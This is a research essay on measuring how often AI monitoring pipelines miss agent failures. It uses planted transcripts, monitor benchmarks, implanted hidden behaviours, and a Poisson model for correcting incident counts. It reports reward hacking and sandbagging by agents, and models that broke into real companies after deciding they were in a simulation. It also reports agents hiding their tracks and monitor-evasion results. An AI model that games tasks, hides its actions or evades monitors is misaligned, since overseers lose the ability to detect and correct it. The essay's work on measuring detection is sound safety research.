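The absence of top-level alerts doesn't show that nothing serious happened. If the monitor caught half of all serious cases, it would have a 6% chance of missing four out of four.

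### Natural and prompted misbehaviour

Two sets of published results give a rough idea of the detectability ratio, which is needed to correct a count of real failures. The larger set is MALT (Manually-reviewed Agentic Labeled Transcripts), which METR built to check its own monitors. It contains 10,919 transcripts of agents working on software and research problems, from 21 models and 403 tasks.

In some of these transcripts, a model misbehaved without being told to. These include 103 cases of reward hacking, in which a model gets around a task's constraints instead of doing the task properly. In another 1,505 transcripts, METR told a model to misbehave, mostly by sandbagging, or deliberately performing worse than it could.

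METR set the monitors to wrongly flag 5% of harmless runs, about as many as its staff could check. At that setting, the best monitors caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging. The reward hacking was natural, while most of the sandbagging was prompted, so these figures could be read as a detectability ratio of 0.87/0.78, or about 1.12, which would mean natural misbehaviour is slightly easier to find than planted misbehaviour.

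I don't think that interpretation is reliable, because the two groups differ in what the models did as well as in why they did it. Sandbagging may be harder to detect whether or not somebody prompts it. METR warns that real sandbagging could be very subtle and that some of it may be impossible to detect from a transcript, but many of METR's prompted examples are obvious.

The natural cases may also be unusually easy to detect, because METR found them through odd scores, keyword searches and automatic classification, then checked them by hand. Another 8,229 transcripts were labelled harmless without individual review, and METR expects about 6% of those labels to be wrong. That would add about 490 transcripts with some misbehaviour, perhaps minor, to the roughly 170 natural cases in the reviewed part of the collection. If so, the searches found only about a quarter of the natural cases. This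 estimate is very rough because METR did not choose which transcripts to review at random.

The ratio also appears to be below one for Anthropic's second monitor. The later version flagged 5 of 7 real transcripts and all the synthetic ones, which gives a ratio of 0.71, but the 95% interval for its detection probability on real cases runs from 29% to 96%. The early version flagged 6 of the 7 real transcripts and 92% of the synthetic ones, for a ratio of 0.93. The later version therefore caught a larger share of the synthetic transcripts but one fewer real transcript. Here, too, the real and synthetic cases covered different behaviour, since the real ones involved recklessness or security risks and the synthetic ones included scheming.

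A better experiment would compare real and planted cases of the same behaviour. Suppose a developer collected 100 real cases of agents deleting files without permission, made 100 imitations, and ran the same monitor on both. If the monitor flagged 70 of the real cases and 90 of the imitations, the ratio of the real detection rate to the planted one would be 0.78, with a 95% interval of about 0.67 to 0.90. That would be precise enough to be useful, though the real cases would still exclude failures that nobody had noticed.

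The absolute rates in MALT are also a poor guide to how much current pipelines catch. Newer models may well do better than GPT-5, the best monitor METR tested. But a monitor limited to flagging 1% of traffic, like Anthropic's, will usually catch less than it would if allowed to wrongly flag 5%.

### Twenty-two monitors on the same cases

*AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared 22 language models as monitors, 12 proprietary and 10 open. It pairs each of 1,505 examples of misbehaviour with an acceptable response to the same request. Differences between tasks therefore don't affect the comparison of a monitor's miss rate with its false-alarm rate (the share of acceptable responses it flags).

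Miss rates ranged from below 10% to about 70%. Proprietary models such as GPT-5-Mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash missed far fewer cases than most of the open ones. Models with lower miss rates generally raised more false alarms, so miss rates differ partly because some models flag cases more readily than others.

The cases come from three sources:

- Violations of safety rules and permissions include harmful answers that human raters had already compared with better ones, and insecure code from existing data sets.
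- For sycophancy and bias, the researchers added a misleading cue to questions with known answers and kept responses that followed the cue.
- For specification gaming, they hinted at a weakness in how somebody would evaluate the task, without telling the model to cheat.

The last two methods fall between planting a failure and waiting for a natural one. The researchers created the temptation, but the model misbehaved without being told to. The resulting transcripts may be more realistic than those of a model instructed to behave badly.

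The researchers kept a case of specification gaming only if two experts independently agreed on the label. This makes the benchmark more reliable but probably removes ambiguous cases, which monitors would also find harder. A monitor could therefore miss a larger share of ambiguous real failures than of benchmark cases.

Yang and colleagues also trained a small open model on 153,581 examples to see whether learning from easily constructed misbehaviour would help it detect less obvious kinds. The model improved mostly at detecting behaviour similar to the training examples.

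An operator who trains a monitor on the kinds of failure it later plants can overestimate how much the monitor has improved. Suppose the monitor at first catches 80% of planted failures and 60% of real ones, and training raises those figures to 95% and 62%. The ratio of the real catch rate to the planted one falls from 0.75 to about 0.65. The operator would see the share of planted failures missed fall from 20% to 5%, while the share of real failures missed fell only from 40% to 38%.

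### Models with implanted behaviours

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) planted faults, whereas the tests so far planted failures or reused real ones. The researchers trained 56 versions of the model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden tendencies, such as flattering users, inventing citations or secretly favouring one country's interests. They implanted each tendency in two ways and used two methods to train the models not to admit to it, which gives 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

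An AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. An automatic judge counted the audit as a success if any guess was right. The agent audited every model 16 times with each set of tools, so each success rate below comes from 896 audits.

| Tools available to the agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus transcripts from the auditing program Petri | 30.9% |
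| Chat, plus text completion with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus simulated user messages with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus control over how the target's answer begins, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus an adjustment to the target's internal activity meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

Without the helper model, the text-completion, user-message and answer-beginning tools did no better than chat alone, with success rates between 34.5% and 35.0%. All the tools were added to ordinary chat, but the last row shows that an extra tool can still make an audit worse.

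Detection rates varied widely between behaviours, which the averages don't show. With chat alone, the agent identified a model's unusual concern for animals in 60 of 64 audits, but a tendency to defer to mistaken users in only 17 of 64. With the Petri transcripts, it identified them in 37 and 41 audits respectively. Which of these two tools is better therefore depends on what the auditor expects to find, and a different choice of 14 behaviours could change the overall ranking.

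How the researchers implanted a behaviour mattered even more. They trained half the models on documents that described the behaviour and the other half on conversations that demonstrated it. With the best tool, the agent succeeded in about 85% of audits of the models trained on documents. The overall success rate of 58.0% implies that it succeeded in only about 31% of audits of those trained on conversations.

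The same tool was therefore 2.7 times as successful on the document-trained models as on those trained on demonstrations, even though both groups had the same 14 behaviours. It is unclear which rate better predicts how often the tool would find a tendency that arises by accident in ordinary training. If such tendencies were as hard to find as those planted through demonstrations, a test that used only the document-trained models would overestimate the detection rate by a factor of nearly three.

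Even a realistic success rate on AuditBench would apply to faults, so it could not stand in for the miss fraction for failures.

### Planted faults that are not really there

A model may not learn the behaviour that researchers try to implant. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, checked 13 AuditBench models for this before using them in an experiment. They set two criteria in advance. The model had to show the behaviour more than half the time on prompts meant to trigger it. It also had to show the behaviour more often than the ordinary model did, with the lower end of the 95% interval for the difference above 20 percentage points.

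Only 7 of the 13 models passed. The other six were supposed to flatter users, defer to them, promote themselves, favour Russian interests, write reward functions with exploitable flaws, or hide messages in synthetic data.

To see how absent faults affect a detection rate, let v be the share of planted faults that are really present. If a search finds present faults with probability q and reports absent ones with probability g, its measured success rate is

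v × q + (1 − v) × g.

Suppose an auditor examines 13 models and finds the behaviour in 5 of them, a measured detection rate of 38%. If only 7 of the models had the behaviour, including those 5, the true rate is 71%. Correcting a count of 45 real faults with the wrong rate would give an estimate of 117 instead of 63. Equivalent mutants cause the same error in ordinary software.

The measured rate is instead too high if the auditor often reports behaviour that isn't there. In AuditBench, the agent has ten guesses, so a common guess such as flattery might match the answer by luck. A model trained on documents about a behaviour might also describe it without behaving that way. If the auditor reports 5 of the 7 present behaviours and 5 of the 6 absent ones, the measured rate is 77% (10 of 13), higher than the true rate of 71% (5 of 7).

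Kane and colleagues ran the check only on smaller versions based on Qwen3-14B, made with one of the four combinations of training methods, so it doesn't show that 6 out of every 13 AuditBench results are invalid. Sheshadri and colleagues had tested the 56 Llama models and found that every one displayed its behaviour more strongly than the untrained model, though this is an easier test to pass. Their agent also reliably identified flattery and self-promotion in ordinary chat with the Llama versions, although both behaviours failed the check in the Qwen versions. It would therefore be wrong to divide AuditBench's published success rates by 7/13.

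Failing the check also doesn't prove that a behaviour is absent. A model that flatters users on 45% of the trigger prompts fails, and so does a model that flatters on 80% of them when the ordinary model already does so on 70%. The first model could still be a good example of a fault that appears only sometimes.

Excluding every model that rarely or never shows its planted behaviour can make the estimated detection rate too high, because strong and frequent behaviours are probably easier to detect. Researchers could instead report how often each planted behaviour appears and give separate detection rates for weak and strong ones. They should exclude a model only if they have good evidence that the behaviour is absent.

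The filtering also limits the main experiment's conclusions to clear cases. Kane and colleagues retrained a small part of each model on examples of related behaviour, to see whether models with the hidden behaviour learned faster than the ordinary one. The method distinguished all seven remaining models from the ordinary one, but with so few models tested, it could still miss as many as 35% of such clear cases. The researchers do not claim to have established how often the method misses a behaviour or raises a false alarm.

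### Which results describe a working pipeline?

The published results cover quite different parts of the process.

| Result | What it can estimate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's five injected transcripts | Misses in the automatic stages of one working pipeline, very imprecisely |
| Anthropic's flag rates | Misses by its monitors on particular kinds of case |
| Anthropic's search of old transcripts | Misses in one special search, using four known incidents |
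| OpenAI's comparison with employee reports | Misses among cases that employees report |
| MALT | Differences between monitors, with some evidence about natural cases |
| AutoMonitor-Bench | Differences between monitors |
| AuditBench | Differences between auditing tools |

Only the injected transcripts tested whether planted cases in ordinary traffic reach a reviewer. Injecting many more would make the estimate more precise. If the pipeline surfaced 400 out of 500, for instance, the 95% interval would shrink to about 76–83%.

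But Anthropic's researchers review only about 50 sessions a week. If 5% of those were planted, the share the Houston forensic laboratory aims for, reviewers would see two or three planted cases a week and need about three years to get through 400. Injecting all 500 at once would not work either, because the second stage selects only about 30 summaries a week and the planted cases would displace one another.

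Replaying old traffic would avoid both problems. Staff could take the records from 100 past days, add five different planted transcripts to each, and rerun the automatic stages without sending anything to a reviewer. They could measure the reviewers separately by adding a few planted cases each week to those the pipeline had surfaced.

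## Where does the inference break down for AI failures?

An operator can replay old traffic with hundreds of planted transcripts and measure precisely what share of them the pipeline finds. Applying that rate to real failures still assumes that they are about as easy to find as the planted ones. There are several reasons to doubt this for AI systems, and the operator can test or reduce some of them.

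### Kinds of failure that nobody has imagined

A planted set can include only failures that someone has thought of. If nobody at a company has imagined a particular way for an agent to misbehave, the measured detection rate won't cover it.

The operator can at least measure how well the monitor catches failures its builders didn't prepare it for. Suppose the operator lists ten kinds of failure, lets the builders see examples of eight, and tests the monitor on the other two. Doing this five times, with a different pair each time, withholds every kind once. If the monitor catches 90% of the failures it was built to find and 60% of the withheld ones, 60% is the better guess for the share of unfamiliar failures it will catch.

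The estimate from the withheld kinds is probably still too high. The original training data for the monitor's language model may have included descriptions of those kinds, and somebody had to think of all ten kinds to list them. Suppose a fifth of real failures are of kinds that nobody has listed. If the monitor catches 90% of the rest, its overall detection probability could be anywhere from 72% to 92%, depending on how many of the unlisted failures it catches. The operator also has no good way to measure what share of real failures is unlisted.

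Another approach is to search without a list. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) describes a tool for doing this and gives an example of why it is needed. Some agents taking a coding test had looked up the correct answer in the project's change history. When the researchers showed one such action to Claude Opus 4.6, it called the action "a routine investigation step" and rated it not suspicious. It recognised the problem only after reading a report that described the trick.

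Hodoscope splits each transcript into single actions and has a language model summarise each one in general terms, without project-specific details. It then maps the summaries, placing similar ones close together. To compare two or more groups of transcripts, such as those from different AI models doing the same tasks, it highlights regions of the map where one group has many more actions than the others. A person reads a few actions from each highlighted region and decides whether anything is wrong.

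With this tool, the researchers found an unreported flaw in Commit0, a test in which agents rewrite code removed from a project. The project's history still contained the original code, and some agents copied it. After the maintainers removed the history, the score of one model, MiniMax-M2.5, fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and four others lost about 12 points each. The researchers also found two kinds of cheating already known from other tests. Each investigation took less than ten minutes of reading and no more than 12 actions.

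A reviewer following Hodoscope's suggested order would have to read an average of 1, 4 and 3 actions on the three tests before reaching the first clear case of cheating. In random order, the averages were 6, 91 and 29.

These figures measure how quickly a reviewer finds one example of a problem, not the share of problems the reviewer finds. Zhong and colleagues give no detection rate because the tool only suggests what people should look at. To score it, they had to write rules that recognise the cheating, which they could do only for kinds they already knew about. They also warn that the tool needs a suitable comparison group, works less well when every group misbehaves equally often, and may miss a behaviour that occurs in only one or two runs.

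An operator might also estimate how common new kinds of failure are by applying the Good-Turing method, which software testers use for crashes, to the failures already recorded. If 10 kinds have appeared exactly once among 200 recorded failures, the chance that the next recorded failure will be of a new kind is about 10/200, or 5%. This estimate is useful for deciding whether to keep extending the planted set. But a kind that the monitor never flags isn't counted in either number, so the estimate can be low because the monitor is poor.

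### Failures that raise no alarm

Some failures produce an obvious sign, such as an error message or a crashed server, but others look like normal operation. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) classifies 50 incidents by how people discovered them. Thirty-six came from public sources such as court documents, regulators' filings, company reports and the press. The other 14 were composites that Bajaj constructed from patterns of failure in businesses. Of the 36 real incidents, 19 (53%) were "silent", meaning that no monitoring alert fired and someone found the problem through an audit, a manual review or a user's complaint.

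The share varied a good deal with the kind of failure.

| Kind of failure | Real incidents | Silent |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and compliance | 13 | 8 |
| Integration with other software | 10 | 4 |
| Evaluation | 5 | 5 |
| Infrastructure | 4 | 0 |
| Drift in the model's behaviour | 4 | 2 |

Evaluation failures are silent by definition here, because the system that failed is the one that should have raised the alarm. Without them, the share of silent failures falls to 14 of 31, or 45%.

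Using 53% as a miss fraction would be a mistake. Someone eventually discovered all of these incidents, so the sample excludes failures that were never discovered, and the true share of silent failures could be higher. It could also be lower, because a failure that sets off an alarm and is repaired within the hour seldom reaches a court. Many incident-detection pipelines also include user complaints, so a failure that Bajaj calls silent may still have been counted.

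The data set has other weaknesses. Bajaj classified the incidents alone. A second person checked 20 of them and agreed every time, but the agreement covered only the kind of failure, not whether it was silent. One incident, the British Post Office's Horizon scandal, involved accounting software dating from 1999, and few people would call it an AI failure. The 14 composites are Bajaj's own constructions, so they can't confirm how often real failures are silent, although Bajaj argues that the finding is robust because the share barely changes, to 52%, when they are included.

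Even so, the incidents show what a planted set ought to contain. In one, a lawyer filed a brief that cited six court cases invented by ChatGPT. In another, Air Canada's chatbot told a grieving passenger that he could claim a reduced fare after travelling, which was not the airline's policy. Both answers looked normal. An operator can plant answers like these as easily as a transcript in which an agent announces it is about to steal a password. A monitor without access to the airline's policies will probably miss errors like the chatbot's, and the measured detection rate will be low, as it should be. Silent failures bias the estimate only if the planted set contains too few of them.

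Some failures can't be planted as single records, though. Bajaj cites a system whose accuracy stayed between 86% and 88% over five evaluation rounds while the variety of its answers fell by a factor of 6.5. Variety can fall like this without any individual answer being wrong. To test whether anyone would notice, the operator would have to alter a whole batch of records, perhaps by replaying a week of traffic with many of the answers replaced by near-copies of one another. Planted records can't test for a failure if the evidence of it never enters the records, as when a customer follows bad advice and loses money months later.

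### When people disagree about what counts as a failure

A planted failure comes with a correct answer because somebody wrote it to be a failure, but real cases often come without one. Suppose an agent is asked to speed up a set of software tests and deletes the slowest, which was also the only one that exposed a mistake in the agent's own code. If the agent wrote beforehand that the test would reveal its mistake, nearly everyone would call the deletion misbehaviour. If it wrote nothing, the deletion might be dishonest, careless or a reasonable way to save time.

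This makes it hard to test a monitor that looks for intentional misbehaviour. To make a planted case more difficult, a tester will naturally remove the sentence that reveals the agent's intent. If the monitor then lets the transcript through, it may have missed a failure, or it may have been correct because the transcript contained too little evidence of one. The more effort a tester puts into fooling the monitor, the more likely people are to disagree about the resulting cases, so the test is least reliable on the cases that are hardest for the monitor.

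The difficulty mostly disappears if the operator defines failures by their consequences. Whether an agent deleted a file it had been told to keep is a matter of fact, however innocent the transcript looks, so a tester can disguise the deletion as thoroughly as possible without making the right answer uncertain. But this definition leaves out failed attempts, and it doesn't suit behaviour such as deliberately doing poor work, because an honest mistake could produce the same result.

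An operator who wants to include such behaviour can report a range. Suppose reviewers examine a random sample of real sessions and find 20 that they all agree are failures and 30 that they disagree about. The monitor flagged 18 of the clear cases and 9 of the disputed ones. Its detection probability is 90% if only the clear cases count as failures, and 54% if the disputed ones count too. The number of failures in the sample also rises from 20 to 50. A test that planted only unmistakable failures would have given a figure near 90% and would not have shown how much lower it would be under a stricter definition of good behaviour.

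The classification of a failure can change even when the facts are well known. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reported that the company's models had broken into the systems of three organisations during security tests. It described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had been wrongly told that they had no internet access. A month later, Anthropic attributed the incidents to poor operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions. A count of alignment failures that excluded these incidents in July could therefore have included all of them by September.

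### Models that recognise a test or hide what they do

An AI model may behave differently if it recognises a test, and it may take steps to hide its actions, whereas a fault in an ordinary program doesn't become harder to find because somebody is looking for it. Either behaviour would tend to make real failures different from planted ones.

The breaches Anthropic disclosed are recent evidence that models reason about whether a situation is real and can get it wrong. They occurred during "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve secret information. The instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected to the internet.

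Three models responded in different ways:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company in four separate runs. In each run it eventually recognised that the system was real, and it carried on. In two of them it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public library. Early on, it noted that this would be unacceptable on the real internet. It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026.
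- An internal research model broke into a company's application, later concluded that the target was real, and stopped.

These models seem to have acted more recklessly because they believed they were in a test and thought their actions were harmless. In a test of honesty or obedience, the same belief might make a model more careful, so the direction of the effect may depend on the test. Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions, since there were only six runs and nobody had designed them as a comparison.

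There is also recent evidence that agents conceal their actions. In July, agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The Business Times' *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review* reports that investigations by METR and Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, found that roughly 700 agents had acted together and had often tried to cover their tracks. A fabricated transcript in which an agent openly explains what it is doing would be a poor substitute for records of such behaviour, and it could not test for agents that alter or avoid the log.

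The best response is to have a skilled person or another AI model plant cases that are as hard to detect as possible. If this attacker is at least as good at hiding as the agents in real use, the detection rate on the attacker's cases is a minimum for the rate on real cases of the same kind. For example, a monitor that catches 70% of the attacker's cases should miss at most about 30% of real failures of that kind, apart from sampling error. When METR's tester attacked Anthropic's monitor, however, the best method got almost everything through, so the test put almost no limit on the share of real failures the monitor could miss. As models improve, it also becomes harder to argue that a human attacker hides things better than they do.

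If planned attacks show the worst case and ordinary planted cases show the best, the actual detection rate depends on how often real failures involve concealment. Suppose a monitor catches 80% of open misbehaviour and 5% of concealed misbehaviour. If a tenth of failures are concealed, it catches about 73% overall. If half are, it catches about 43%. Records of past failures can't establish the proportion, because concealed failures are the least likely to be recorded.

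A language model used as the monitor might also flag a fabricated transcript because it looks artificial, rather than because it shows misbehaviour. The operator can check for this by fabricating harmless transcripts in the same way. If the monitor flags 1% of real harmless sessions but 8% of fabricated ones, it is partly reacting to signs of fabrication, and its detection rate on planted failures probably overstates how often it catches real ones.

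### When one family of models writes the cases and judges them

Writing hundreds of realistic transcripts by hand is slow, so operators are likely to have a language model write them. The monitor is usually a language model too, often from the same company. The first model may then tend to write the kinds of misbehaviour that the monitor detects, much as human inspectors with the same training tend to notice the same defects.

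The bias can enter before the test begins. Suppose a model writes 100 transcripts, and the operator asks the same model to discard any that don't show misbehaviour. It discards 30, and a monitor running on the same model flags 67 of the remaining 70, a detection rate of 96%. Suppose people then check the discarded transcripts and decide that 20 do show misbehaviour. The monitor would probably have missed most of those. If it missed all 20, its detection rate would be 67 out of 90, or 74%. This filtering could remove cases like the coding agent that looked up answers in the project's history, where Claude Opus 4.6 detected no problem.

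A mixed design can measure part of the problem. The table gives invented results for two model families, each of which writes planted cases and acts as a monitor.

| Monitor | Cases written by family A | Cases written by family B |
|---|---|---|
| Family A | 90% found | 75% found |
| Family B | 70% found | 85% found |

Each monitor does better on cases written by its own family. The average rate is 87.5% when the writer and monitor are from the same family and 72.5% when they aren't, so an operator who used one family for both would report a rate about 15 points higher. Adding cases written by people would extend the comparison.

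The lower figure may not be the right one for real failures. If a company's agents come from the same model family as its monitor, real transcripts are also in a style that the monitor knows well, and the planted cases should match that style. The operator needs ideas for failures, and people to decide which cases count, from outside the family. Even then, all the major language models may overlook the same things, because they have learned from much of the same text.

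Training the monitor on the planted cases, or on similar ones, also inflates the measured detection rate. Public collections of misbehaviour therefore become less useful for measurement as companies train on them. An operator can keep a private set of cases and replace it regularly, or write new cases after the monitor's training data were collected.

### How long a measured rate stays valid

A detection rate applies only to one combination of agent, monitor and use. Operators often change each of these, sometimes without considering that the change could affect detection.

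Zhong and colleagues asked four language models to look for cheating in transcripts of agents that had been given impossible coding tasks. They set each model to raise false alarms on 5% of honest transcripts, then repeated the test after adding six examples of cheating to each model's instructions.

| Monitor | Found with the original instructions | Found with six examples added |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% |
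| GPT-4.1 | 36% | 44% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 71% | 65% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 86% | 58% |

Replacing GPT-4.1 with GPT-5.4-mini cuts the share of cheating that the monitor misses from 64% to 14%. Adding six helpful-looking examples to GPT-5.4-mini's instructions raises that share to 42%. The researchers suggest that the examples may have made the stronger model focus on those tricks and rely less on its own judgement. An operator who added the examples but kept using the old detection rate would underestimate the share of missed cheating by a factor of three.

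To catch such effects, the operator can keep a fixed set of planted cases and rerun it after every change to the monitor or its instructions. This takes little effort and works well for changes to the monitor, but it works badly for changes to the agents because the old cases still represent the old agents' failures. A monitor could still find 90% of a set written in January while missing most of the new failures that appear when the agents switch to a more capable model in June. The same problem arises when the operator gives existing agents a new job, since failures in answering customers' emails may look nothing like failures in writing code.

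Frequent changes also limit precision. If an operator plants 20 cases a month and the pipeline finds 16, the 95% interval for that month's detection probability is 56% to 94%. Combining a year of results would give a much narrower interval, but if the monitor had changed every month, the combined figure would average twelve different monitors, eleven of them no longer in use.

### Two late discoveries

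Failures discovered long after they happened are a useful check on a planted set, because the operator can see whether the set contained anything like them. Several such failures were found in the summer of 2026.

On 18 June, an agent running on an OpenAI model gained unauthorised access to a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent was researching public medical spending, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that OpenAI discovered the access in mid-August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the access occurred. The government's own systems had not detected it either.

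The breaches at Anthropic went unnoticed for even longer. The table also includes the January breach that the company's first review missed.

| Event | When it happened | When the developer found it | What led to the discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach by an early Claude Opus 4.6 | January | August | Gathering transcripts for METR |
| Breaches by three other Claude models | From April | 24 July | A review after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack |
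| Access to the Medicare website | 18 June | Mid-August | A review of past activity after the same attack |

Someone would surely have thought to plant cases of this general kind, since an agent breaking into somebody else's computer is one of the first failures most people would list. But a planted transcript has to include details, and the details of these cases would have been much harder to think of.

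The Medicare agent was trying to answer a question about public spending. It sent its commands through the website's public reporting interface, without an account or a password, so the record may have looked much like ordinary use of a public site. Someone writing a planted break-in would more likely have an agent steal a password or scan a network for weaknesses, and a monitor could catch every transcript of that kind but still miss this one.

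In Anthropic's case, the models were supposed to attack imaginary companies, so a monitor reading the records would have had to distinguish those attacks from attacks on real companies. In one exercise, the imaginary company had the same name as a real website. To plant a convincing example, someone would have had to suspect that the test environment was connected to the internet, but Anthropic and the partner that ran the environment both believed it was not. The mistaken belief that allowed the breaches would therefore also have kept similar examples out of the planted set.

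A search for unusual behaviour might not have helped much, because the first three breaches involved only 6 of the 141,006 runs Anthropic reviewed, which is probably too few to stand out on a map of actions.

A much simpler planted fault might have worked. Before each exercise, a script on the test machine could have tried to reach a harmless address outside it. A successful attempt would have shown that the machine was not isolated and, if nobody noticed, that nobody was watching. Designing this test doesn't require predicting how an AI model might misbehave, only checking the shared belief that the machine is isolated. Anthropic says that checking every route to the internet beforehand and monitoring the records in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

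The operator should keep a dated list of the kinds of failure in the planted set, so that late discoveries can serve as a proper check. The list needs enough detail that nobody can easily decide afterwards that "unauthorised access" covered everything. When a failure is discovered late, the operator can compare it with the list and run its transcript through the monitor that was in use at the time. If the monitor flags the transcript, the failure was missed for another reason, perhaps because nobody had sampled that traffic. If the monitor misses it even though the list covered that kind of failure, the planted versions were too easy to detect.

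Over time this gives a rough measure of how complete the planted set is. If 8 of 20 late discoveries had no counterpart on the list, the set lacked about 40% of such failures, with a 95% interval of 19% to 64%. The figure applies only to failures that somebody eventually found, and it depends on how hard people looked. Most of the discoveries in the table came from searches prompted by the attack on Hugging Face. A company that never rechecks its old records will make few late discoveries, so its planted set will look complete.

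## How should a measured detection rate correct an incident count?

Suppose a company confirms 12 incidents in a quarter in which its AI agents run a million sessions. It also plants 50 failures, and its pipeline finds 35 of them, or 70%. If real incidents are as easy to find as planted ones, there were about 12/0.7, or 17 incidents. If they are half as easy to find (a detectability ratio of 0.5), the pipeline has a 35% chance of finding each one, and there were about 34. To judge how far to trust either figure, the company needs a model of how incidents happen and how the pipeline finds them.

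### From the true rate to the detected count

Let λ be the unknown rate of incidents per session and T the number of sessions, so that λT incidents happen in an average quarter. If they happen independently and at a steady rate, the number in any one quarter follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare events. Suppose the pipeline detects each one independently with probability p. The probability of x detected incidents and u missed ones is then

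[e^(−λT) (λT)^(x+u) / (x+u)!] × C(x+u, x) p^x (1−p)^u,

which rearranges into a product of two Poisson probabilities:

[e^(−λTp) (λTp)^x / x!] × [e^(−λT(1−p)) (λT(1−p))^u / u!].

The detected count is therefore Poisson with mean λTp, and the missed count is Poisson with mean λT(1−p), a result statisticians call *thinning*. With 34 incidents expected and a detection probability of 35%, the pipeline detects about 12 and misses about 22 on average.

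*A Hierarchical Framework for Correcting Under-Reporting in Count Data* (Stoner, Economou and Drummond, 2018) applies this model to tuberculosis in Brazil. *ACME* (Wolpert, 2015) applies it to birds and bats killed by wind turbines, where p accounts for carcasses that scavengers remove as well as those that searchers miss.

Incidents may not be independent. If one bad software update caused 10 of the 12 incidents, the quarter provides much less information than 12 independent incidents would, and the intervals below are too narrow. Stoner and colleagues suggest the negative binomial distribution for counts that vary more than the Poisson allows. Thinning still multiplies the mean by p.

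The 12 incidents must also have happened in the quarter. At wind farms, searchers sometimes find a carcass that they missed on an earlier visit. Wolpert points out that older formulas assumed that either all missed carcasses remain findable or none do, while his own allows for any fraction in between. An AI incident that happens in January but is confirmed in August causes the same problem. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) estimates how long reports take to arrive and adjusts recent figures for that delay. A company with its own records can count incidents by the date they happened and give reviewers as much time to find them as they get to find planted cases.

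### Why the count alone is not enough

An incident rate of 17 per million sessions with 70% detection produces an average of about 12 detected incidents per million sessions, and so does a rate of 120 per million with 10% detection. The distribution of the detected count depends only on the product λTp, so no statistical method can distinguish these cases from the count alone. Collecting ten more quarters of data would give a more precise estimate of the product but would not separate the incident rate from the detection rate.

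Stoner and colleagues had this problem because every region of Brazil under-reports tuberculosis to some degree. To fill the gap, they used the World Health Organization's estimates of the national detection rate, which were 91%, 84% and 87% for three successive years. They turned these into a prior distribution, which describes what values are plausible before looking at the counts, and made it wider than the published intervals implied. They then used data on how promptly patients were treated to help estimate how reporting differed between regions. Regions with the slowest treatment had about two thirds the reporting probability of regions with the fastest.

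In their simulations, the intervals usually contained the true counts unless the prior was both confident and wrong. Having some complete counts reduced the uncertainty more than having a stronger prior did. For AI incidents, a complete count would mean carefully reviewing every session in a random sample. This is impractical at 34 incidents per million sessions, because a sample of 10,000 would contain only 0.3 incidents on average. Planted cases supply the missing information about p with far less effort, except for the detectability ratio.

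### Adding the uncertainty

The calculation needs a distribution for each unknown quantity.

Before the test, we assume that every value from 0 to 1 is equally plausible for the probability of detecting a planted fault. After 35 detections and 15 misses, this probability has a beta distribution with parameters 36 and 16. The distribution's mean is 69%, and 95% of it lies between 56% and 81%.

A gamma distribution with shape a and rate parameter b is the convenient prior for the expected number of incidents in a quarter. After 12 detected incidents, the shape becomes a + 12 and the rate parameter becomes b + p. Without earlier information, Wolpert uses a = ½ and b = 0, which gives a shape of 12.5 and a rate parameter of p. He can also fit a and b to the counts from earlier searches, which typically narrows the intervals.

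An expert estimates the detectability ratio. In this example, the expert thinks the middle value is 0.5 and is 95% sure that the ratio is between 0.25 and 1. A log-normal distribution fits this estimate. Mengesha and colleagues describe uncertain quantities the same way, with a middle value and a factor by which it could be wrong in either direction, which is two in this example.

A computer can combine the three by repeating these steps many times:

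1. Draw a planted detection probability from the beta distribution.
2. Draw a ratio from the expert's distribution and multiply the two to get p, discarding the rare results above 100%.
3. Draw the expected number of incidents from the gamma distribution with that p.
4. Draw the number of missed incidents from a Poisson distribution with mean (1 − p) times that expected number, and add the 12 that the company found.

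The prior for the rate is so vague that the 12 incidents provide practically no information about p, so the first two steps don't use them. The median total is about 35, and 95% of the totals fall between 16 and 83. The table shows what contributes to the width of this range.

| What is uncertain | 95% interval for the number of incidents |
|---|---|
| Chance only, with detection at exactly 35% | 22–53 |
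| Chance and the planted detection probability | 21–57 |
| Chance, the planted detection probability and the ratio | 16–83 |
| The same, but with unlimited planted cases | 16–80 |
| The same, with 50 planted cases but a ratio between 0.35 and 0.71 | 19–64 |

Planting an unlimited number of cases would lower the top of the interval only from 83 to 80. Halving the expert's uncertainty (on a logarithmic scale) would lower it to 64. An approximate formula for the variance of the logarithm of the estimated rate explains the difference:

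1/12 + 0.3/(0.7 × 50) + 0.354² = 0.083 + 0.009 + 0.125.

The terms for the 12 incidents, the 50 planted cases and the ratio contribute about 38%, 4% and 58% of the total. With 500 planted cases, the planted-case term falls to 0.001 and the total hardly changes. A company that has already planted 50 cases should therefore spend its effort on comparing real failures with imitations of them.

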